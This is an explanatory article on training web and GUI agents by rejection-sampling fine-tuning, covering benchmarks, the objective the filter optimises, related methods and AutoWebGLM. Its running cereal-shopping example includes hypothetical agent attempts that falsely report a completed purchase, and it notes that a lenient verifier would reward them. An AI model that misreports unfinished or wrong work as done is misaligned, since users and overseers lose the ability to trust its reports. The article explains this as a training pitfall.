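# Rejection-Sampling Fine-Tuning for Web and GUI Agents

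## Web and GUI agents and how they are trained

A web agent is an AI model that operates websites for a person. It reads pages, clicks, types and scrolls until it finishes a task given in ordinary language. A GUI agent does the same in any graphical user interface, meaning the windows, buttons and menus of a desktop program or phone app. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is one way to train these agents. The model attempts many tasks, then learns to imitate only the attempts that pass a check for success. Whether this produces a better agent depends a good deal on what an attempt consists of and how success is checked.

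### What an agent sees and does

The agent is built around a language model, often one that takes in images as well as text. *A Survey of WebAgents* (Ning, Liang and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents by whether this model receives text, screenshots or both. The text may be the page's HTML, the code from which a browser draws the page. Designers usually simplify the HTML first, because the raw HTML of a shop page is very long and much of it concerns layout. The text may instead be the accessibility tree, a shorter outline of the page's headings, links, buttons and input fields, which browsers build for the screen readers that blind people use.

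A button on a shop page might appear in the HTML as `<button id="add-1047" class="btn-lg">Add to cart</button>`, in the accessibility tree as `[37] button "Add to cart"`, and in a screenshot as a patch of orange pixels. An agent that reads the tree can reply "click 37", but one that works from the screenshot has to give coordinates, so it must locate the button in the image, which researchers call grounding.

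Both formats have drawbacks. Ning and colleagues point out that textual descriptions are wordy and vary between environments. A screenshot shows the interface as its designers intended, but only the part that fits on the screen. Some agents combine the two by drawing boxes around the clickable elements of a screenshot, so that the model can choose an element by naming its box. Grounding was long a weakness of screenshot agents but is now much less of one. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test, compared with 76.9% for the company's previous model.

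An agent can take only a few kinds of action. It can click, type text, scroll, press a key, or go back a page, and it ends the attempt by giving a final answer. Some agents can also ask the user a question or run commands on the computer without going through the screen.

The agent works in a loop. It receives an observation (the current page in one of the formats above), chooses an action, and the website changes in response, which produces the next observation. Language models choose by assigning probabilities to possible outputs, so the model amounts to a rule for giving probabilities to the next action. Researchers call this rule the policy and write it as

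$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid g, h_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $g$ is the task, and $h_t$ is the history so far: every earlier observation and action, and the current observation. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers, which training adjusts. In practice many agents receive a trimmed history, such as the current page and a list of past actions.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a sequence that starts with the first page the agent saw, followed by the model's written reasoning, its action and the resulting page, repeating until the last observation. The record also includes the agent's final answer, if it gives one.

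Suppose the task is "buy the cheapest cereal in this category". The shop lists forty cereals over two pages, the most popular first, and the cheapest is a box of oat flakes on the second page. Because the policy only assigns probabilities, the same model can attempt the errand three times and do three different things:

- In the first attempt it sorts the list by price, opens the oat flakes, puts them in the cart, goes through the checkout, places the order and answers that it has bought them.
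- In the second it does the same as far as the cart. Then it stops and answers that it has bought the oat flakes. The shop has no order.
- In the third it never sorts the list. It picks the cheapest box on the first page, pays for it, and answers that it has bought the cheapest cereal. There is an order, for the wrong box.

All three attempts end with the same cheerful message, but only the first succeeds. The second makes the same clicks as the first until the last few steps. The third fails because of one omission near the start, though every later step is competent.

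### The test environments

Training or testing an agent requires websites or applications with set tasks and a way to score them. Six such environments appear often in research on training agents, and four of them use a program to check whether the agent succeeded.

MiniWoB++ is a collection of tiny artificial web pages, each with a small task such as pressing the right button or filling in a short form, and a script in the page scores the result. WebArena is far closer to real use, with six websites that researchers run on their own machines, including a shop, a forum and a map. Lù and colleagues describe its checks as rules that experts write for each task. AndroidWorld sets tasks in apps on a simulated Android phone, and OSWorld sets them on a desktop computer with ordinary office and media software. In both, programs inspect the state of the device after the agent finishes.

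The other two, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, test agents on live public websites and use a model to judge the results. (WebVoyager is also the name of an agent from the same researchers.) Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites, and its standard judge is a prompted model called WebJudge.

The split is largely for practical reasons. If the cereal shop runs on the researchers' own server, a program can check its database for a new order containing one box of oat flakes, and the researchers can then reset the shop for the next attempt. On a real retailer's site, nobody outside the company can read the orders, so the evidence is limited to what the agent's screenshots show.

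### How good agents are in late 2026

Agents have nearly solved the original OSWorld. In 2024, when it was released, the best agents failed almost nine tasks in ten. By August 2026, the leading system on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official ranking for a corrected edition of the test, completed 90.2% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, completed 86.0% without using the accessibility tree or coding commands. The test no longer separates strong models well. In a table that R&D World (2026) published in June, four Anthropic models scored between 83.4% and 85.4%.

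Those tasks are short, though, taking a person a median of about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, replaces them with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following a tutorial, picking the right amount out of messy receipts, recovering an employee's details from an old report and reacting to an email that arrives halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, completed 20.6% of these workflows and earned 54.8% in partial credit.

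The gap between those last two numbers comes from the scoring. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints each, and an agent earns partial credit for the checkpoints that are satisfied when it stops. For the stricter measure, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests an agent on the same benchmark, counts a task as complete only if its final score is exactly 1. Under such a scheme, the cereal attempt that stopped at the cart could earn credit for finding the right box and putting it in the cart, but would still count as a failure.

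Autumn scores are higher, but most of the headline figures count partial credit. On the part of OSWorld 2.0 that runs without internet access, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation of its speed. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model could fill out forms and navigate web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists both partial credit and completion rates for two other systems. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, earned 73.0% in partial credit and completed 28.25% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% and completed 41.7%, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. Both agents earned about three quarters of the available credit but left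 more than half of the long tasks unfinished. OpenAI has since released a successor to Astra, and in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, it promises further improvement in computer use.

Small models now do better on everyday web tasks than much larger models did in 2024. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained a family of open models to imitate machine-generated trajectories that had passed a set of checks. The 9-billion-parameter model scores 86.6% on WebVoyager and 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web, where its similarly sized predecessor scored about 34%. The 27-billion-parameter model scores 72.3% on Online-Mind2Web.

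### Learning from demonstrations

A general-purpose language model has read a great deal about shops and checkouts, but reading gives it little practice in operating them. The most direct remedy is to show it. Somebody carries out the errand while software records each page and each click, and the result is a demonstration: a trajectory that serves as an example to copy. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model so that it gives higher probability to the recorded actions. Over a set $D$ of demonstrations, it minimises

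$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in D} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid g, h_t)$$

where $\tau$ is one demonstration and the inner sum runs over its steps. If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to the recorded click on "sort by price", that step adds about 1.6 to the total. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, it adds about 0.2. The observations enter only as context, since the agent does not have to produce the web pages. If the record includes written reasoning, the model usually learns to reproduce that too.

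The formula doesn't account for whether an attempt succeeded. If $D$ included the cereal attempt that stopped at the cart, training would raise the probability of its false final answer just as it raises the probability of a correct click. This matters less with human demonstrations because the people who make them mostly do the task correctly, but it is hard to collect enough demonstrations.

The internet has vast amounts of text for training language models but hardly any step-by-step records of people using websites, as Awadallah and colleagues point out. They consider human demonstrations too expensive and slow to collect. Records of real professional work would be the most useful, but they are the hardest to get. *OSWorld 2.0* reports from its own task gathering that people rarely share such workflows, which often involve sensitive data or proprietary tools, and that public material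 leans towards introductory tutorials.

Longer tasks take more labor to demonstrate. A thousand demonstrations take about 33 hours at two minutes each. At 1.6 hours each, they take 1,600 hours, or forty working weeks for one person, not counting the time to set up the tasks or check the results. By contrast, Awadallah and colleagues put the cost of the machine-made trajectories in their earlier pipeline at roughly one dollar per task, including checks.

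Demonstrations on live sites also go stale when a site changes its layout or a date in the task passes. Logging in, paying and sending messages rarely appear in data from live sites, whether a person or an agent produces it, because these steps have real consequences. The same team had trained its earlier model, Fara-7B, to stop before any irreversible step, such as a payment. On the cereal errand, such an agent would fill the cart and stop. To teach the remaining steps, the researchers built imitation websites where an agent can place orders without spending real money.

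Imitation has a weakness that more recordings would not remove. A demonstrator who knows the shop sorts the list, picks the oat flakes and pays, so the recording never shows the wrong box in the cart or how to take it out. A model trained on such recordings will sometimes make a mistake and reach a page unlike those it has practised on, where its next choice is more likely to be poor as well. The recording contains only the pages that followed the demonstrator's clicks and does not show where a different click would have led. For the same reason, training treats a good alternative, such as typing "cereal" into the search box and sorting the results, as a departure from the example.

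These slips add up over a long task. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and never recovers from one, it finishes a 30-step task 74% of the time and a 300-step task about 5% of the time. If it could repair half of its mistakes, its success rate on the 300-step task would rise to about 22%. Real mistakes are neither independent nor always fatal, so these numbers only illustrate how much recovery matters in long tasks.

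The results of *OSWorld 2.0* are consistent with this. Completion falls towards zero on the longest workflows even where partial scores stay high, and agents use less than 7% of their budget to detect and repair their own errors. This is weak evidence against imitation in particular, because the paper does not trace the behavior to any training method, and the commercial models it tested were also trained in other ways. People can also record demonstrations in which they deliberately make and correct mistakes, but this takes even more of their time, and they would have to guess which mistakes the model will make.

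When an agent attempts the errand itself, its trajectories include the mistakes it actually makes, so nobody has to guess them, and sometimes they show it recovering. These trajectories cost little, but most of them may be failures. Two of the three attempts at the cereal would be bad training examples, so the trajectories have to be filtered before the model is trained on them.

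## The method of sampling, judging, keeping and retraining

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has seven steps, the last of them optional:

1. Choose a set of tasks whose outcome something can check. Researchers call whatever does the checking a verifier, whether it is a program, a model or a mixture of the two.
2. Have the model attempt each task $k$ times, drawing its actions at random according to its own probabilities, so that the attempts differ.
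3. Run the verifier on every trajectory.
4. Keep the trajectories that the verifier accepts.
5. Remove duplicates, and cap the number of trajectories that any one task may contribute.
6. Fine-tune the model on what is left, with the same loss as for human demonstrations.
7. Return to step 2 with the new model.

Of the three attempts at the cereal errand, only the one that ordered the oat flakes should survive step 4.

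Implementations vary widely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rejection sampling as very widely used but poorly documented, with no canonical implementation. *BrowserAgent* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairly simple version to train a 7-billion-parameter web agent that answers questions by browsing a local copy of Wikipedia. The model first learns to imitate 5,300 trajectories from GPT-4.1. It then attempts each training question four times, and a program compares its final answers with the reference answer. The researchers keep only questions that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and take one correct trajectory from each. They also mix some of the GPT-4.1 data back in so that the model does not forget the answer format.

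When several attempts at a question are correct, Yu and colleagues choose the one with the most reasoning steps, because they treat more steps as a sign of deeper thinking. That may be reasonable for questions that need several facts, but on a shopping task the longest successful attempt may be long only because the agent got lost. Any filter beyond success changes what the model learns to do, so the designer has to decide whether that change is desirable. *Iris* (2026), which trains a search agent, also removes short trajectories, on the grounds that a direct lookup could have answered the question. It drops runs that got stuck in loops or made runaway tool calls, even if their answers were correct.

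Duplicates are common because a model that can do a task tends to do it the same way each time. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand school mathematics problems. Their 7-billion-parameter model produced an average of 53 correct solutions per problem, but these used about five different lists of equations. The researchers kept one solution per list, since training on all the correct solutions gave similar accuracy and took much longer. A 33-billion-parameter model produced more correct solutions, about 89 per problem, but fewer than three distinct ones. Fine-tuning raised the small model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% but did not improve the large model's. The researchers attributed the large model's result mainly to the lack of variety in its solutions.

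Web trajectories have no equivalent of the equation list for identifying duplicates. *Iris* removes only exact copies and keeps distinct attempts at the same question. On a live shopping site, however, a changed advertisement can make two trajectories with identical clicks look different.

### Where the method comes from

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) brought the loop to language models. They had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on arithmetic, common-sense and school mathematics problems, and kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. They fine-tuned the original model on this reasoning, then sampled again from the fine-tuned model. At first, the model got less than 1% of two-digit additions right. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of additions right on numbers of up to five digits. They were inspired by Expert Iteration, a 2017 reinforcement-learning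 technique in which a fast player learns to imitate a slower, stronger one.

Zelikman and colleagues also ran into the method's most basic limit, which is that a problem with no correct attempt provides no solution to train on. The loop stalled once the model stopped solving new problems. They then showed the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint from the training example. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Beyond Human Data* and got many more solutions that had a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

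The name came a little later, in July 2023, when *Llama 2*, Meta's report on its chat models, used the phrase "Rejection Sampling fine-tuning". A month later, Yuan and colleagues shortened it to RFT in their work on mathematics, which papers on agents usually cite. In statistics, rejection sampling is used when a distribution is hard to sample directly. It draws from an easier distribution and accepts each draw with a calculated probability. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes this general version, then notes that in practice samples are accepted on the outcome check alone. If the target is the model's own correct outputs, the acceptance probability is 1 for a correct output and 0 for any other, so the method reduces to a filter.

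In ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues repeated the loop with larger models on competition mathematics and programming. They trained the original model afresh in each round instead of continuing from the previous round's model. Training afresh did about as well on the trained tasks and much better on others.

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents call nearly the same method filtered behaviour cloning, where "behaviour cloning" is their term for imitation. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes the name from 2021 work by Emmons and colleagues, and the name is still in use. The robotics paper *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) collects attempts in rounds, adds the successful ones to a dataset that includes the expert demonstrations, and continues training from the latest model. *AutoWebGLM* (Lai,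 Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied the version of the method used in mathematics to web browsing.

### What the training optimises

The filter looks like common sense, but it also has a precise mathematical meaning. The probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces the trajectory $\tau$ on task $g$ is

$$p_\theta(\tau \mid g) = P(o_0 \mid g)\,\prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid g, h_t)\; P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

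where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ supplies the agent's actions, and $P$ the website's responses. Let $R(\tau)$ be 1 if the trajectory succeeds and 0 if it fails, and suppose for now that the verifier is always right. The model's success probability on the task is then $s_\theta(g) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau \mid g)\,R(\tau)$. If $\theta_0$ stands for the model that did the sampling, the kept trajectories follow the distribution

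$$q(\tau \mid g) = \frac{R(\tau)\; p_{\theta_0}(\tau \mid g)}{s_{\theta_0}(g)}$$

The kept trajectories follow the policy's own distribution conditioned on success, so they contain only behavior the model could already produce. If the model succeeds by sorting the list three times as often as by reading both pages, the kept trajectories have the same ratio, at least until someone removes duplicates.

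Fine-tuning raises the logarithm of a kept trajectory's probability. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the website's responses do not depend on $\theta$, so their terms vanish when one takes the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau \mid g) = \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid g, h_t)$$

The method therefore needs no model of how the shop's website behaves. Supervised fine-tuning computes the right-hand side when it trains the agent to imitate the trajectory's actions.

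The gradient of the success probability turns out to contain the same expression. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla_\theta s_\theta(g) = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau \mid g) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau \mid g)\big]$$

The method samples trajectories from the model, discards the failures, and sums the imitation gradients of the successes. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out the connection to policy gradients for *STaR*, where the filter acts as the 0-or-1 reward. So if each kept trajectory counts once, the first step of fine-tuning follows, on average, the gradient of expected success over the sampled tasks.

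Many designers prefer each task to count equally, however many successes it produced. Dividing a task's contribution by its number of successes turns the average gradient into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau \mid g)\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta s_\theta(g)}{s_\theta(g)} = \nabla_\theta \log s_\theta(g)$$

at $\theta = \theta_0$. Training now climbs the logarithm of success, under which an improvement from 0.02 to 0.04 is worth as much as one from 0.45 to 0.9. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both derive this result. They also work out the correction for a finite number of attempts. A task contributes only if at least one of its $k$ attempts succeeds, which multiplies its average gradient by $1-(1-s)^k$. For hard tasks the real objective is therefore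 weaker than the logarithm, and it approaches the logarithm as $k$ grows.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues for maximising the logarithm of success probability because it puts more emphasis on hard tasks, and reports gains in mathematical reasoning. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm to plain success probability. On a single task the two objectives rank policies identically, and a flexible enough model would maximise both by always succeeding. In practice, a model improves on some tasks before others, and the choice of objective determines the order.

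All of this describes the first step. Once $\theta$ has moved, the gradient of success is an average over the trajectories that the updated model would produce, while the training set still holds those of the old one. For a single task, the discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = -\log s_\theta(g) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\theta)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero if the two are identical. The symbol $q_\theta$ is the distribution of the updated model's successful trajectories. Up to a constant, fine-tuning on equally weighted tasks minimises the left-hand side. At the start of training, $q_\theta$ equals $q$, so the last term is zero and only success matters. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case.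 The last term also has no gradient at that point, because zero is its minimum. Once $q_\theta$ moves away from $q$, the term does have a gradient, which pulls the model back towards the old mix of successes, three by sorting for every one by reading both pages, even if that mix is no longer the best.

Because the last term in the equation cannot be negative, log success must rise by at least as much as the left-hand side falls. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) makes the general point that imitating filtered data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that this bound becomes looser as the model departs from the one that generated the data. Qin and Springenberg tighten it by reweighting the training examples as the model changes. A simpler remedy is to train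 briefly and then sample again.

The guarantee applies to the full distribution $q$, but a real training set is a small sample from it. A model that makes many passes over a few dozen trajectories can lower its loss by memorising them. Imitation also cannot reproduce the luck that some successful trajectories depended on. If a shop's checkout crashes at random in one attempt out of ten and the agent never recovers, every kept trajectory shows a working checkout, but the trained agent will still encounter the crashes.

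### Sixty-four attempts at four tasks

Suppose an agent makes 64 attempts at each of four tasks, and its chances of success on a single attempt are 0.9, 0.3, 0.02 and 0. The shares in the table are based on the expected number of kept trajectories.

| Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes in 64 attempts | Chance of at least one success | Share of the data with no cap | Share with a cap of four per task |
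|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 57.6 | nearly 100% | 74% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 19.2 | nearly 100% | 25% | 43% |
| 0.02 | 1.3 | 73% | 2% | 14% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without a cap, almost three quarters of the training data come from the task the agent already completes nine times out of ten. A cap of four shifts the balance towards the harder tasks but keeps only about nine of the 78 trajectories. Keeping one randomly chosen success per task has the same average effect on the first step as weighting the tasks equally, but with more noise. The cap therefore moves the objective from expected success towards log success, even if the designer added it only to keep the data varied.

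The task with a 2% chance of success produces no successes in 27% of runs of 64 attempts, and its record is then identical to that of the impossible task. Doubling the number of attempts to 128 raises its chance of appearing in the data to about 92%. Davis and Recht describe a variant that keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of successes for every task, which would follow the logarithm exactly. This variant would need 50 attempts per success on average for the 2% task, and would never stop sampling the impossible one.

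Whether so many attempts are practical depends on how fast the browsers run. Yu and colleagues report that earlier set-ups completed one or two attempts a minute, while theirs completed more than 50 by running dozens of browsers in parallel on a single 32-core server. At that rate, the 256 attempts in the example would take about five minutes instead of two to four hours, although attempts at a long errand would take longer than their Wikipedia questions.

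The bias towards easy tasks also appears in real training runs. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated store built from over a million Amazon products. They began with successful trajectories from GPT-4, which solved about 35% of the training tasks. In later rounds the smaller model solved some of the remaining tasks, but roughly half of the remaining tasks stayed unsolved, so they never entered the data. In many of the failures, the agent picked an unsuitable product from the first page of results instead of going to the next page.

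### How it differs from related methods

Best-of-$n$ selection also samples and judges outputs, but it leaves the model unchanged. Each time someone uses the model, it produces several outputs, and a verifier or reward model picks one. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on the selected outputs. With a perfect verifier, eight attempts per task would raise an agent's success rate from 30% to 94% without any training. But the user would pay for all eight attempts, and on a real shopping site some of the failed ones would place unwanted orders. With fine-tuning, the repeated attempts take place in a test environment that researchers can reset.

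Preference training learns from pairs of outputs, one better than the other. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. The cereal attempt that succeeded and the one that stopped at the cart have identical clicks up to the cart, so the terms for those clicks cancel and training acts only on the mistaken decision to stop. The attempt that bought the wrong box is less suitable because it departs from the successful one near the beginning, and training would lower the probability of all its later steps, including a flawless checkout. Lan and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier DPO-based method for agents. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning avoids the problem because it doesn't train on failed attempts.

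Online reinforcement learning samples new trajectories after every update or every few updates, and usually learns from failures too. GRPO, a common algorithm, weights each attempt by subtracting the average reward of all attempts at the same task and dividing by their standard deviation. On the task with a 2% chance, a success gets a weight of about +7 and a failure about −0.14. On the 90% task, a success gets +0.33 and a failure −3. If all attempts fail, their weights are all zero, so GRPO learns nothing from the impossible task either.

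A method that ignores failures still moves in the right direction on average, because subtracting a fixed number from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. Including failures reduces noise. When an agent succeeds nine times out of ten, its successes mostly reflect its usual behavior, and the rare failure is more informative about what to change. How much this matters in practice is disputed. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training on successes alone was competitive with GRPO on reasoning problems, whereas *Agent Q* (2024), which trains web agents, uses success-only training mostly as a baseline for comparison.

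In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher model. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, distinguishes this from self-evolution, in which a model repeatedly trains on data it generated itself. Distillation does not need a filter, because the student can imitate everything the teacher does, including its mistakes.

### Cases on the boundary

Developers often filter training data generated by a teacher model, and the terminology for this is loose. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes rejection fine-tuning as a procedure in which a teacher such as GPT-4 generates the responses. The *Llama 2* report uses the term "distilling" for a similar procedure, in which Meta sampled only from its largest chat model and trained the smaller ones on the filtered results. The Fara-1.5 models were also trained on filtered synthetic data.

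It is simplest to call all of these rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because the steps are the same, and to state who generated the data. When a teacher's successes replace $q$, the KL equation still holds, but its last term no longer starts at zero. The loss can then fall because the student learns the teacher's way of doing tasks, even if it succeeds no more often. However, the teacher can supply successes on tasks where the student's own chance of success is zero, which self-sampling cannot do. Lan and colleagues use both sources in turn, as do many agent pipelines.

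*WebGym*, a large training environment for web agents, describes its method as online reinforcement learning with the REINFORCE algorithm. The method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on websites absent from training from 26.2% to 42.9%. Its objective sums the log-probabilities of the actions in successful trajectories and gives failures zero weight, so each update is the same as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The difference is in timing. Singh and colleagues hold the sampling model fixed for a whole round, whereas an online method keeps collecting data with the latest version. If the rounds in rejection-sampling fine-tuning shrink to a single update, this difference disappears. It is therefore more useful to compare papers by how old their training data are and what weight they give failures than by what they call their methods.

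Some filters rank trajectories instead of judging each one on its own. *Llama 2* kept the best of several answers according to a reward model, and *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) describes filtered behaviour cloning as imitating a fixed top share of the trajectories. Ranking suits chat, where answers are better or worse but seldom simply wrong. Filters for web tasks also need an absolute standard, because if the agent fails a task in all 64 attempts, ranking would still keep the best failure.

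### The argument for a better agent

The case for the method is that an agent trained on its filtered attempts will succeed more often than it did before, including on errands that nobody sampled. Four premises support it:

1. The agent sometimes succeeds at the sampled tasks. Where its chance is zero, there is nothing to keep and the gradient is zero. Where the chance is merely small, the number of attempts decides whether the task appears in the data at all.
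2. The judge separates successes from failures, convincing failures included. The derivation assumed that $R(\tau)$ records real success. In practice it records the verifier's opinion, so training raises the probability of whatever the verifier accepts. A verifier that relied on the agent's closing message would accept all three attempts at the cereal.
3. An accepted trajectory is worth imitating at every step. The loss gives each action in a kept trajectory the same weight. If the agent put the wrong box in the cart, noticed, took it out and then bought the right one, fine-tuning would teach the mistake along with the correction.
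4. The gain carries over to tasks and sites that were not sampled. The gradient concerns average success on the training tasks alone. An agent could improve on them by learning that the oat flakes are on the second page, which is no help in another shop.

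## AutoWebGLM and filtering by the environment's own checks

A judge is easiest to trust when it is a program that can look up what the agent did. Lai and colleagues had such programs when they trained AutoWebGLM, a 2024 web agent built on ChatGLM3-6B, an open 6-billion-parameter language model. They trained it in three stages: imitation of demonstrations, preference training with DPO, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The last stage used only about 240 successful trajectories and more than doubled the agent's score on WebArena.

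### What the agent reads and writes

AutoWebGLM works mainly from HTML, which a program shortens before the model receives it. The program starts from a list of elements to keep. For each one, it marks the elements that enclose it, the elements inside it and its neighbours, up to set limits. It then deletes everything unmarked, along with any element that has no text or attributes of its own and contains at most one other element. On the cereal page, this might keep the "Add to cart" button and the product's name and price, and drop the nested boxes that only position them on the screen.

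The model also receives the task, the open tabs, its position on the page and a list of its previous commands, which is meant to stop it from endlessly repeating a failed click. It replies with one of ten commands: click, hover, select an option, type, scroll, go back or forward, jump to an address, switch tabs, ask the user to step in, or finish with an answer. It adds a short comment giving its reason.

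### Demonstrations from people and models

To build a large set of simple one-step examples, the researchers first asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to invent both the task and the command that solves it. The commands were wrong too often, and the errors were hard to detect, so the researchers generated the command first instead. Rules picked an element that existed on a page and formed a valid command for it, and GPT-3.5-Turbo then wrote a task that the command would accomplish. For a click on "sort by price", it might write "show the cheapest products first". The model also wrote questions and answers about what pages and their components are for.

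Longer tasks required human annotators. The researchers prompted models to propose 50 tasks for each website and kept about 20 that looked feasible. Twenty annotators spent a month carrying out tasks in a browser that recorded their actions. GPT-4 then generated an intention for every step from each complete recording. AutoWebGLM therefore learned to imitate GPT-4's reconstruction of the reasoning, which may differ from what the annotator was thinking.

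The result was about 10,000 trajectories. The researchers added the training sets of MiniWoB++ and Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing sessions. Supervised fine-tuning began with the simple examples and moved on to the long tasks. Most of the improvement came from the long tasks, which people had recorded. With the existing training sets alone, the agent completed 44.3% of attempts on MiniWoB++. Adding the simple examples raised this to 48.3%, adding only the long tasks raised it to 78.9%, and adding both raised it to 81.7%. On WebArena, the agent scored 2.5% with the simple examples, 7.6% with the long tasks and 8.3% with both. The researchers also credit the easy-to-hard order, but they report no run on the same data in shuffled order.

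### Preference training on the agent's own errors

After this stage the agent copied the style of the demonstrations but sometimes ignored the current page or what it had already done. To correct this, Lai and colleagues sampled 20 outputs for each item in the long-task data and kept the items that the model got right between 1 and 19 times. They dropped items it always got right because there was no error to learn from, and items it always got wrong because they suspected a fault in the data. An item the model gets right 2% of the time has a one-in-three chance of passing this filter, and one it gets right 90% of the time has an 88% chance. They then removed duplicate errors and paired the remaining errors with the recorded correct answers, which gave about 13,000 pairs.

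The DPO loss for such pairs comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is everything the model receives, $y_w$ is the correct output and $y_l$ the wrong one. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, so the ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made the output $y$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, which was 0.15 for AutoWebGLM, controls how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference. Each pair's gradient gets more weight when the model favours the wrong output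 more than the reference does.

In the AutoWebGLM paper, the bracket after $\sigma$ closes too early and leaves out the term for the wrong output. Minimising the expression as printed would push the wrong output's probability towards zero without limit, so the bracket's placement is presumably a printing error.

Training with DPO alone was unstable. Lai and colleagues do not trace the cause, but one known weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose the correct click starts at 0.6 and a wrong one at 0.3. Moving them to 0.75 and 0.15 gives the same loss as moving them to 0.5 and 0.1, although the second change makes the correct click less likely. The researchers added the ordinary supervised loss on the correct output, which penalises such a fall, and training became more stable.

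DPO raised the agent's score on Mind2Web from 56.7% to 59.5%, and on the researchers' own test, AutoWebBench, from 61.8% to 62.7%. Both tests compare single steps with a recording. The number of whole tasks the agent finished hardly changed. Its score on WebArena rose from 8.3% to 8.5%, or about two tasks out of 812, and its score on MiniWoB++ fell from 81.7% to 80.8%. The DPO data also came from recordings, so the agent had not yet learned from the outcomes of its own attempts.

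### Sampling in two test environments

For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the agent attempted whole tasks in MiniWoB++ and WebArena, which differ greatly in how easily they supply tasks and checks.

MiniWoB++ automatically varies the names, dates and items in its tasks, and the page scores each attempt. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as an extension of an earlier collection. Lai and colleagues generated more queries for some tasks than for others, depending on difficulty, and had the agent attempt them. They kept about 15,000 successful trajectories containing 66,000 steps, an average of four to five steps each.

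Even with the environment's own checks, the designer has to decide what counts as success. By default, a positive score shrinks as time runs out, and some tasks give partial credit, according to the *Reward* page of the Farama Foundation's current documentation. A filter that accepted any positive score could let in attempts that were only partly right. Most published work uses a stricter reward of 1 for success and −1 for anything else. The AutoWebGLM paper states only that the environment judged the attempts.

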